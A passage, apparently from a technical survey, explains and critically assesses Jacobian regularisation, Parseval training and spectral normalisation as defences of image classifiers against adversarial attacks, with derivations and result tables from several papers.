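where α² is the mean of the squared singular values of S. It is zero whenever all singular values are equal, whatever their common size. The target is thus the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The product of the condition numbers of all layers and activation functions bounds the relative change in the output for a given relative change in the input. Dividing S by a constant leaves its condition number unchanged but divides the penalty by the square of that constant, so training can also lower the penalty by shrinking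 S, without improving the condition number. A small penalty therefore guarantees a good condition number only if the smallest singular value is not too small, and the algorithm discards small singular values to ensure this. Neither the penalty nor the bound takes account of the margin.

They used two attacks that take a single gradient step and two, called Jitter and Mixup, that take five. They did not use PGD or AutoAttack. One of the single-step attacks, which they call ℓ2-FGSM, divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, so only the input value with the largest gradient moves by the full ε. Ordinary FGSM moves every value by ε and is, to first order, the stronger attack at the same ε.

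On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network (a standard convolutional design) kept 34.97 per cent accuracy under ℓ2-FGSM with ε = 0.3. Compressing the network by about 94 per cent reduced this to 28.74 per cent, and the penalty brought it back to 32.77 per cent, recovering most of the loss. The penalty helped a compressed vision transformer more, raising its accuracy from 30.32 to 38.05 per cent, above the uncompressed model's 32.09 per cent.

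The most striking gain is against the Mixup attack. At ε = 0.75, the uncompressed VGG16 kept 16.12 per cent accuracy and the compressed network with the penalty kept 81.26 per cent. However, a single-step attack with ε = 0.3 reduced the same regularised network to 32.77 per cent. Both attacks limit the largest change to any input value, so every perturbation allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.75. The network's robust accuracy at 0.75 can therefore be no higher than about 33 per cent. For most of the images the network classified correctly under Mixup, the attack missed adversarial examples that the weaker single-step attack had found.

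## Penalising the Jacobian: the studies of 2018 and 2019

Whereas Parseval training constrains each layer separately, Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the whole network at the training images. The idea predates research on adversarial examples in neural networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the training loss, so that small changes in the input would change the output less. They called this double backpropagation and aimed to improve accuracy on new data. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, proposed a penalty on the Jacobian as a defence but thought it required too much computation, so they instead penalised the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the previous layer. This raised the average distortion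 that an attacker needed on all four of their MNIST networks, for example from 0.084 to 0.107 for the smallest network and from 0.095 to 0.106 for a convolutional one. The attack had no fixed limit on distortion and still succeeded on every image.

A layerwise penalty is stricter than necessary, because it also counts amplification that a later layer cancels. In the earlier example with two matrices, W₁ triples the first coordinate and W₂ then halves it. The squared Frobenius norms of the two matrices sum to 13.5, but the squared norm of their product is only 3.25. For this reason, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) argue in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that layerwise penalties restrict what a network can learn more than a penalty on the whole Jacobian does. *DREG* (2026) nevertheless returns to a layerwise penalty, as a general-purpose regulariser. Each unit contributes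 to this penalty the squared slope of its activation function times the squared length of its row of weights.

### From the margin to a distance

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the whole network. Their loss for training images x₁ to x_N is

loss = Σᵢ CE(xᵢ) + λ · √( Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F² )

where CE is the cross-entropy, ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They take the Jacobian at the logits, before the softmax.

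They justify the penalty with a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Let z be the logits, c the correct class and k any other class. Let a and b be the gradients of z_c and z_k with respect to the input, which are two rows of the Jacobian. If the network were linear, the Euclidean distance to the boundary between the two classes would be

d_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖a − b‖₂

as in DeepFool. For any two vectors, the squared lengths of their sum and their difference add up to 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². Therefore

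‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖² − ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) ≤ 2‖J‖_F²

The last step holds because ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared lengths of all rows, of which a and b are only two. Every d_k is thus at least (z_c − z_k)/(√2·‖J‖_F). The smallest difference z_c − z_k is the margin, which gives

d ≥ margin / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

In the two-matrix example, the margin is 1 and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 1.803. The lower bound on the distance is 0.392, and the actual distance is 0.555. The bound is exact only if rows a and b of the Jacobian have equal length and point in opposite directions, and all other rows are zero.

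### Why the logits do not simply shrink

As the two-matrix example showed, scaling down all logits makes the Jacobian smaller but does not move the boundary. Minimising the penalty alone would shrink the logits in this way until they no longer depended on the input. The cross-entropy counteracts this because it falls as the margin grows.

How strongly the cross-entropy discourages shrinking the logits depends on the margin. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones have the same logit, which is lower than the correct one by a margin m. The cross-entropy is then ln(1 + 9e^(−m)). Halving the logits reduces a margin of 10 to 5 and raises the loss only from 0.0004 to 0.059. Repeated halving soon raises the loss much more, and a fall in the margin from 2 to 1 raises it from 0.80 to 1.46. The cross-entropy therefore prevents the logits from collapsing, but a network with large margins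 can lower its Jacobian penalty considerably by shrinking its logits, without becoming more robust.

Jakubovitz and Giryes's measurements fit this account. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm at the test images from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the average perturbation DeepFool needed grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the size of the perturbation were proportional to the margin divided by the norm, the margin would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

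A heavier penalty can reduce both robustness and accuracy. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance peaked at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1 reduced it slightly and lowered the accuracy on unchanged images from 98.44 to 95.24 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose until λ = 2 and then fell, while accuracy dropped from 89.16 per cent at λ = 0.5 to 81.46 per cent at λ = 5.

### Why the bound holds only to first order

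The derivation treats the network as linear between the image and the decision boundary. As a counterexample, consider a network with a single input x whose margin is 1 when x is within 0.1 of zero and falls with a slope of 10 outside that interval. At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is infinite, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.2.

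The inequality becomes a guarantee if ‖J‖_F stays below some number B everywhere within a radius r of the image. Then no perturbation shorter than both r and margin/(√2·B) can change the prediction. The training penalty doesn't provide such a B, because it measures the Jacobian only at the training images.

In the same MNIST experiment, Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the norm at the perturbed images that DeepFool produced, which indicates how much it changes on the way to the boundary. The norm was 34 per cent higher there than at the original images in the undefended network (0.188 against 0.14) and 75 per cent higher in the regularised network (0.055 against 0.0315). The penalty made the network flatter at both points, but proportionally more so at the original images, so the norm at an image is a more optimistic guide to the distance to the boundary after regularisation than before.

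Their second justification is that a smaller Jacobian makes the decision boundaries less curved, but this depends on a doubtful approximation. They replace the matrix of second derivatives of each logit with a product of first derivatives. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their true second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

### The DeepFool results

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, first in the ordinary way and then with the penalty. A defender can therefore apply the penalty to a network that is already trained. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unchanged images and the average ℓ2 norm of the DeepFool perturbation as a percentage of the image's norm.

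| Training | MNIST: accuracy | DeepFool | CIFAR-10: accuracy | DeepFool | CIFAR-100: accuracy | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 | 59.64 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 | 60.67 | 1.23 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 | 62.55 | 0.76 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 | – | – |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 | 59.20 | 1.55 |
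| Jacobian penalty + adversarial | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 | 60.38 | 3.34 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty almost tripled the perturbation that DeepFool needed, from 1.21 to 3.42 per cent of the image's Euclidean length, without reducing accuracy. Adding adversarial training raised this to 6.03 per cent. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 if its values run from 0 to 1, so these figures correspond to perturbations of roughly 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8.

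These values can be compared only within a single study. One undefended CIFAR-10 network in the *Deep Defense* experiments scored 4.20 per cent, higher than the Jacobian penalty alone achieved here. An average is also a poor measure of robustness at any particular perturbation budget, because a few images very far from the decision boundary can raise it.

Adversarial training on its own raised the average perturbation needed to change a CIFAR-10 prediction only from 1.21 to 1.23 per cent of the image's norm, which shows how weak this baseline was. In a separate MNIST experiment, Jakubovitz and Giryes generated adversarial images with DeepFool and varied their share of each training batch. A share of 10 per cent worked best, with an average perturbation of 23.73 per cent. At a share of 50 per cent, the average fell to 18.74 per cent, below that of the undefended network. DeepFool stops as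 soon as the prediction changes, so its images lie just across the current decision boundary. Training on them is less demanding than training on images that maximise the loss within a fixed perturbation size. The finding that the Jacobian penalty beats adversarial training therefore applies to this weak form of it.

The comparison with cross-Lipschitz regularisation also needs care. That method penalises the squared difference between the gradients of every pair of logits. Summed over all ordered pairs of K classes, with a_k as the gradient of logit k and s as the sum of all these gradients, the penalty is

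Σⱼ Σₖ ‖a_k − a_j‖² = 2K·‖J‖_F² − 2‖s‖²

A network can make s zero without changing any prediction by subtracting the average of the last layer's class weight vectors from each of them. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is then 2K times the squared Frobenius norm, so the gap between the two methods in the table may come mostly from the weight of the penalty and the square root in the Jacobian version. Jakubovitz and Giryes left cross-Lipschitz regularisation out of the CIFAR-100 comparison because evaluating all pairs took too long, but the identity requires only K gradients.

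The input-gradient penalty has a clearer disadvantage. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes, so the penalty is small even if the Jacobian is large. A later version of the penalty nevertheless did much better on ImageNet.

The choice of layer to penalise also matters. On MNIST, the DeepFool figure was 34.24 per cent with the penalty on the Jacobian of the logits, 28.16 per cent with it on the second-to-last layer, and 23.19 per cent with it one layer earlier. The layers after the penalised one can restore the lost scale with larger weights. An earlier layer also has more outputs, 1,024 instead of 10 in this network, so its Jacobian takes more computation.

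### FGSM, JSMA and the missing PGD test

Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than adversarial training and the two other penalties on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy further. The third attack, JSMA, maps how much each pixel influences the prediction and changes the most influential one at each step. The Jacobian penalty did best among the individual defences against JSMA on CIFAR-10, but the input-gradient penalty did better on MNIST.

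Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to the choice of norm. JSMA minimises the number of pixels it changes, regardless of the size of each change. If it changes n pixels by an amount A each, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is √n·|A|. A defence that increases the Euclidean distance to the boundary can therefore force the attacker to make larger changes without changing many more pixels.

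They did not use PGD, although they cite the work of Mądry and colleagues. DeepFool and JSMA take many steps, but neither searches for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget, and FGSM takes only one step. The results show that the penalty makes a network harder to fool with these three attacks, but they do not establish the network's robust accuracy against an attacker who makes full use of a given budget.

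### Estimating the norm with one random vector

Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every class, which is a lot of computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues used a random estimate that needs only one additional pass. Varga and colleagues had already used the same estimate in 2017 to improve accuracy on new data, but did not analyse its error.

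Let C be the number of classes and v a random row vector of length 1 with C entries, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. Then vJ is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian, and its squared length is

‖vJ‖² = v·J·Jᵀ·vᵀ = Σⱼ Σₖ vⱼ·vₖ·(J·Jᵀ)ⱼₖ

For j ≠ k, the average of vⱼ·vₖ is zero, because v is just as likely to have the opposite sign in coordinate j. The averages of the squares vₖ² are all equal by symmetry. Since the squares add up to 1, each average is 1/C. Only the diagonal of J·Jᵀ remains, and its entries are the squared lengths of the rows:

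E‖vJ‖² = (1/C) · Σₖ (J·Jᵀ)ₖₖ = ‖J‖_F² / C

Multiplying by C gives

‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vJ‖²

The vector vJ is cheap to compute because it is the gradient of a single number, v·z, with respect to the input. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the logits z of every image.
2. For every image, draw C values from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives v.
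3. Add up v·z over the batch and differentiate the sum with respect to the images. Because each image normally affects only its own logits, one backward pass yields vJ for all of them.
4. Average ‖vJ‖² over the batch and multiply by C.
5. Multiply the result by λ/2, add it to the ordinary loss and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

With several random vectors per image, the algorithm averages their estimates.

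In the two-matrix example, J = diag(1.5, 1) and ‖J‖_F² = 3.25. The vector v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2·1.5² = 4.5, and v = (0, 1) gives 2·1² = 2. The average estimate over all directions is exactly 3.25.

A single estimate can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation can reach 122 per cent of the true value. The bound rises little with more classes and stays below 2 even for ImageNet. The error is largest when the Jacobian J has only one non-zero singular value, and it disappears when J has C equal singular values, because every v then gives the correct result. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces the largest possible standard deviation from 122 to about 12 per cent. In their MNIST experiment, training with one random vector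 gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty.

This made training take about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training for a small MNIST network, and about twice as much for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with 7-step PGD takes about eight times as much.

Statisticians have used this kind of estimate since 1989. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) traces the computation of Frobenius norms from vector products to Hutchinson's trace estimator, which uses such products to approximate the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers still estimate Jacobian penalties with random vectors. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also draws the vectors in the output space, because random vectors in the input space would require an additional forward pass.

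### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues first compared their penalty with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They chose λ = 0.01 based on accuracy on MNIST images, both clean and with random noise, and used the same value for CIFAR-10 without further tuning. The CIFAR-10 figures below are for a small convolutional network, and accuracy is in per cent.

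| Regularisation | MNIST: accuracy | Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the norm on MNIST by a factor of 30 without loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Weight decay alone had also reduced the norm considerably on both datasets, which matters for the attack tests because the comparison networks there used weight decay. The absolute values also depend on the network and the pixel scaling. Jakubovitz and Giryes had reported a norm of only 0.14 for their undefended MNIST network.

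Hoffman and colleagues then used two iterative attacks. PGD took steps of 1/255 and could change each pixel by up to 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no such limit and set its constant c by ten rounds of binary search. They plotted test accuracy against attack strength. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than adversarial training under both attacks, and combining the two improved it further. They also found that a defender can typically double the distance at which an attack succeeds by varying λ before clean accuracy suffers much.

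Hoffman and colleagues again used a mild form of adversarial training as a baseline. They generated the training images with FGSM, not PGD, and drew the budget for each image at random between 0 and 0.01. Their PGD attack on MNIST allowed changes of up to 0.125, more than twelve times the largest training budget, and the common MNIST budget of 0.3 is thirty times that largest training budget.

The CIFAR-10 appendix tests a ResNet-18 as well as the small convolutional network. The penalty helped against random noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against strong PGD attacks. The researchers suspect that these mixed results are an artefact of PGD. PGD needed larger perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack to fool the same networks, and the penalty changes the loss surface on which PGD searches.

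Another detail points to weak attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some CIFAR-10 images for the ResNet-18, even with no limit on the perturbation. Without such a limit, an attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so these failures show a flaw in the search rather than robustness in the network. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they had not carefully tuned the attack. Their curves may therefore overstate this network's accuracy under attack. Researchers later used AutoAttack to check other Jacobian-regularised networks for the same problem.

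They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet once for each of λ = 0, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. The penalty improved accuracy under both attacks, with PGD limited to 16/255 as on CIFAR-10, but had no visible effect on accuracy under random noise. They call these results preliminary. They compared only different strengths of the penalty, so the experiment shows that the method is computationally feasible with 1,000 classes, but not how it compares with adversarial training at that scale.

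A more recent test found much smaller gains. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with several penalties on the Jacobian. The Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under two-step PGD from 11.7 to 13.3 per cent, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 24.4 to 23.5 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 20.2 to 20.7 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Their own penalty did better, with 14.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 23.4 per cent on TinyImageNet under PGD. It penalises the logits' sensitivity to the input value that affects them most, instead of adding up their sensitivity to every input value. Two-step PGD is a weak attack, so these figures are upper limits for the accuracy under a thorough one.

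### The 2024 theory of Wu and Li

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to the quantity that adversarial training minimises, the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. Their argument for an ℓ2 budget ε has three steps:

1. As before, an attacker can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖₂ to first order, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
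2. By the chain rule, ‖g‖₂ ≤ L·‖J‖_F, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, again at most √2 for the cross-entropy.
3. For any number t, t ≤ (1 + t²)/2. Setting t = L·‖J‖_F turns the norm into the squared norm of the usual penalty.

Together they give

adversarial loss ≲ clean loss + ε/2 + (ε/2)·L²·‖J‖_F²

where ≲ indicates that the inequality holds only for the linear approximation of the loss. The bound resembles the one behind Parseval networks, but with the Jacobian at one image in place of the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. It is therefore much smaller in practice, and it is no longer a guarantee.

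For an ℓ∞ budget, the same reasoning gives a different penalty, ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries. Here the relevant Lipschitz constant of the cross-entropy is at most 1. Unlike the Frobenius norm, this penalty matches the attacker's norm.

Wu and Li also prove a bound on how far the penalised loss on new data can exceed the penalised loss on the training data. The proof assumes a fully connected ReLU network without biases, no hidden unit whose input is exactly zero, and bounded inputs, weights, loss and Jacobian norms. The condition on hidden units is stronger than it appears, because the proof requires the Jacobian's norm to change gradually between any two permitted settings of the weights, whereas the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off.

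The resulting limit shrinks with smaller Jacobian norms, which supports using the penalty, but it is far too large to predict a test result. It contains the factor 12·√(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training images. The network in the paper's experiment has roughly 100,000 weights and 1,000 training images, so this factor alone is about 120, whereas a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

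In that experiment, Wu and Li trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked it with 20-step PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The penalty weight in the table includes ε. The norm is the squared Frobenius norm for the ℓ2 attack and the sum of absolute entries for the ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy on the test images is in per cent.

| Attack | Penalty weight | Jacobian norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
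|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 | 1280 | 89.5 | 69.2 |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6 | 87.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 2289 | 89.5 | 70.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7 | 87.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8 | 88.7 |

Even the lightest penalty raised accuracy under PGD by about 17 percentage points. It also raised clean accuracy, as one might expect from a regulariser when training images are scarce. Increasing the ℓ2 penalty tenfold then reduced the squared norm by more than two thirds but added less than one percentage point to accuracy under attack.

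The bound requires a penalty weight equal to ε, which is 0.5 for the ℓ2 attack and 0.03 for the ℓ∞ attack, but the largest weights in the experiment were 0.1 and 0.005. Wu and Li used smaller weights because they expected the full penalty to be too strong. The loss they minimised is therefore not the upper bound from the derivation. For one setting, they show that throughout training it stayed above the loss PGD reached. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so this supports the bound but does not confirm it. The ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.03 is a tenth of the usual value for MNIST, and the experiment includes no adversarially trained network for comparison.

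## Spectral normalisation during adversarial training

Jacobian regularisation takes at least one extra backward pass through the network for every batch. Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices takes less computation, because it involves only the weights and a single number per layer. Unlike Parseval training, it doesn't push the smaller singular values towards 1. Researchers first used it to improve accuracy on new images and then to stabilise image generators. In 2018 a group at Stanford added it to adversarial training to correct a weakness of adversarially trained networks, which withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones.

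### Power iteration

Computing every singular value of a large weight matrix W after each training step would take too long. Most of these methods therefore estimate only the largest one, by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute W·v and divide the result by its length. Call this u.
3. Compute Wᵀ·u and divide the result by its length. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed, then take uᵀ·W·v as the estimate of the spectral norm σ(W).

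Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. If v starts with equal parts in both directions for the matrix diag(3, 0.5) from the earlier example, the first part is 36 times the second after one round, and the estimate is 2.960. After two rounds the estimate is 2.99997. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, the first part would grow by only 7 per cent per round relative to the second, so the direction would converge slowly. The estimate could still never fall below 2.9.

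The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because uᵀ·W·v is at most σ(W) for any unit vectors u and v. Dividing by the estimate can therefore leave the matrix with a norm slightly above the target, which matters when the norm is used to certify robustness.

One round per training step is common. The weights change little between steps, so the old v is a good starting point and the estimate improves during training. Pan and Mishra (2021) argue in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* that a single round is inaccurate in most cases, and propose an approximation based on Fourier transforms.

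### A penalty for better accuracy, a normalisation for image generators

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty on the spectral norms to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · Σ σ(W)²

with the sum running over all layers. The gradient of σ²/2 is σ·u·vᵀ, where u and v are the vectors from power iteration, so the penalty shrinks the matrix only in its most amplified direction. Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared singular values and shrinks the matrix in every direction, which can discard information about the input.

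Yoshida and Miyato aimed to raise accuracy on unchanged test images, especially after training with very large batches, which tends to lower it. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best accuracy in all four of their settings. For example, a VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5 per cent, compared with 86.3 per cent with weight decay and 85.8 per cent with no regularisation. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty in two of the four.

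A year later, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the penalty with a division:

W̄ = W / σ(W)

Spectral normalisation was developed for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training often becomes unstable if the discriminator's output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Spectral normalisation prevents this by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, which fixes the norm at 1. A spectral-norm penalty lowers the norms but doesn't set them to a particular value.

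The two methods also affect training differently. Because the network uses W̄, the training gradient must account for the division. Miyato and colleagues show that this subtracts a multiple of u·vᵀ from the ordinary gradient, as a penalty on the largest singular value would. The multiple depends on the current batch, whereas the 2017 penalty has a fixed weight λ and does not depend on the data.

### A cap instead of a fixed norm

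Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) studied the gap between training and test robustness in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. After adversarial training, their AlexNet, a small convolutional network, correctly classified 99 per cent of its CIFAR-10 training images under a PGD attack, but only 50 per cent of the test images. AlexNet could also memorise randomly assigned labels despite adversarial training, though spectral normalisation made this much harder.

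They used a looser rule than Miyato and colleagues:

W_SN = W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

The user chooses β, the cap on a matrix's spectral norm. With β = 1.6, the rule divides a matrix with a spectral norm of 4 by 2.5 and leaves a matrix with a norm of 1.2 unchanged. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* had already used this rule, and Farnia and colleagues found that training was faster with it than with every norm fixed at β.

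The layerwise bound implies that five layers, each capped at 1.6, can stretch a change in the input by at most 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. A higher β restricts the network less and lets it form larger margins. Farnia and colleagues tried four to six values of β in each experiment and chose among them by accuracy on 500 validation images.

### Normalising the kernel or the convolution

Yoshida and Miyato arranged a convolution's kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and applied power iteration to that matrix, as did Miyato and colleagues. As with Parseval networks, the norm of this matrix isn't the norm of the convolution, because neighbouring patches overlap.

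No single constant can exactly convert the spectral norm of a kernel's matrix into that of the convolution, even for kernels of the same size, although Miyato and colleagues assumed that the two norms differ only by a predefined constant. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine entries equal to 1/3 becomes a single-row matrix with a spectral norm of 1. Applied to a uniform grey image, it triples every value away from the edges, because its entries sum to 3. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere also has a matrix norm of 1, but it leaves the image unchanged.

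Farnia and colleagues normalised the kernels of an AlexNet with two convolutional layers, setting β to 1.6. They measured norms of 1.60 for the kernels, but 7.72 and 7.45 for the convolutions. Together, the two layers allowed about 22 times as much amplification as β was meant to permit.

To fix this, they run power iteration on the convolution itself. They replace the product W·v with the convolution of v, using the layer's own stride and padding, and the product Wᵀ·u with the transposed convolution that deep-learning libraries already provide. This way, they never have to write out the large matrix that represents the convolution. Both convolutional layers then had norms of 1.60. Spectral normalisation lengthened adversarial training of AlexNet with PGD by only about 5 per cent.

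With normalised kernels, AlexNet's accuracy under attack was 100 per cent on the training images and 55 per cent on the validation images. With normalised convolutions, it was 92 per cent on the training images and 60 per cent on the validation images. The comparison favours normalised convolutions, because Farnia and colleagues chose β = 1.6 for them and reused that value for the kernels. A smaller β might have worked better for the kernels.

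### The generalisation bound and its assumption

The theoretical argument for the cap is a bound on test error under attack. With high probability, this error is at most the share of training images whose margin under attack is no more than a chosen value γ, plus an extra term. The extra term shrinks as the number of training images or γ grows. For a single-step ℓ2 attack, its main factor is

P · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S)

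where P is the product of the spectral norms of all layers and S is the sum of the products for the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. Lower spectral norms therefore reduce the bound, roughly in proportion to P at small budgets and faster at large ones. A further factor measures how evenly the singular values of each matrix are spread. It doesn't change when a matrix is divided by a constant.

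The constant κ is an assumed lower bound on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, at every point within ε of the data. Farnia and colleagues need this bound because the attack moves along the gradient divided by its length. Where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction, so two nearly identical networks may face quite different adversarial examples.

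The assumption is hard to justify for a good classifier. When a network is confident and correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes, and robust training encourages a loss that is flat around the images. Farnia and colleagues plotted the gradient lengths at the training images for normalised AlexNets and concluded that the assumption held. But the theorem requires it to hold at every point near the data and for every network in the class, which measurements at a sample of images can't establish. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, although the experiments include them.

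Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, note that the bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero, and they prove a similar bound without the assumption. They consider the lowest margin a network reaches anywhere within the budget, rather than the margin at the point a particular attack finds. If two networks have almost the same weights, their margins are close at the point where the first has its lowest margin. The second network's lowest margin can't be higher than its margin at that point, so it is at most slightly higher than the first's. The same argument applies with the networks swapped, so the two lowest margins must be close, whatever the networks' gradients. The resulting bound doesn't contain the factor in brackets and covers every attack within the budget.

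Neither bound predicts the error rate. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. Rescaling the weights doesn't help by itself, because the bound depends on P divided by γ and, as in the two-matrix example, the margins shrink by the same factor as P. To help, the cap has to lead training to a network with a lower P/γ. It apparently did so for AlexNet, where Farnia and colleagues calculated bounds about 100,000 times tighter with the cap after adversarial training with gradient attacks.

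### The 42 combinations

Farnia and colleagues trained networks with and without the spectral-norm cap in 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. Ten used ordinary training and 32 used adversarial training. The adversarial training used single-step attacks, PGD, or an attack with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation but a penalty that grows with its squared length. They measured each adversarially trained network's accuracy under the kind of attack used to train it.

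PGD took 15 steps. The ℓ2 budget was 5 per cent of the images' average ℓ2 norm, or about 2.44 for CIFAR-10. The average norm was therefore about 49. It would be roughly 30 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the images had probably been standardised. If one standard deviation is about 0.25 on the original scale, the budget is about 0.6 on that scale. The table shows accuracy under PGD in per cent, first without and then with spectral normalisation.

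| Dataset and network | Budget | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ∞ | 99 → 86 | 44 → 54 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ2 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 58 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ∞ | 98 → 62 | 48 → 56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ2 | 99 → 100 | 49 → 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ∞ | 98 → 72 | 44 → 53 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers, fully connected | ℓ2 | 93 → 66 | 35 → 48 |
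| SVHN, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 100 → 85 | 78 → 81 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ℓ2 | 99 → 100 | 97 → 97 |

Test accuracy under attack rose in 27 of the 32 adversarially trained combinations and stayed the same in the other five, a far more consistent result than that of Parseval training. In most of the rows above, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed because training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. For ResNet under the ℓ2 attack, however, training accuracy rose from 99 to 100 per cent, and the gap shrank only from 50 to 45 percentage points.

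The baselines were weak, though. Farnia and colleagues used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation in these experiments so that they could isolate the effect of the cap, but a network with no regularisation has more overfitting to correct. After ordinary training, their ResNet reached only 80 per cent accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, whereas the wide residual network in the Parseval experiments had reached 95.63 per cent.

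A separate comparison on AlexNet with PGD shows how much of the gain other methods can provide:

| Regularisation | Training accuracy under PGD | Validation accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 |
| Batch normalisation | 100 | 54 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 |
| Spectral normalisation | 92 | 60 |

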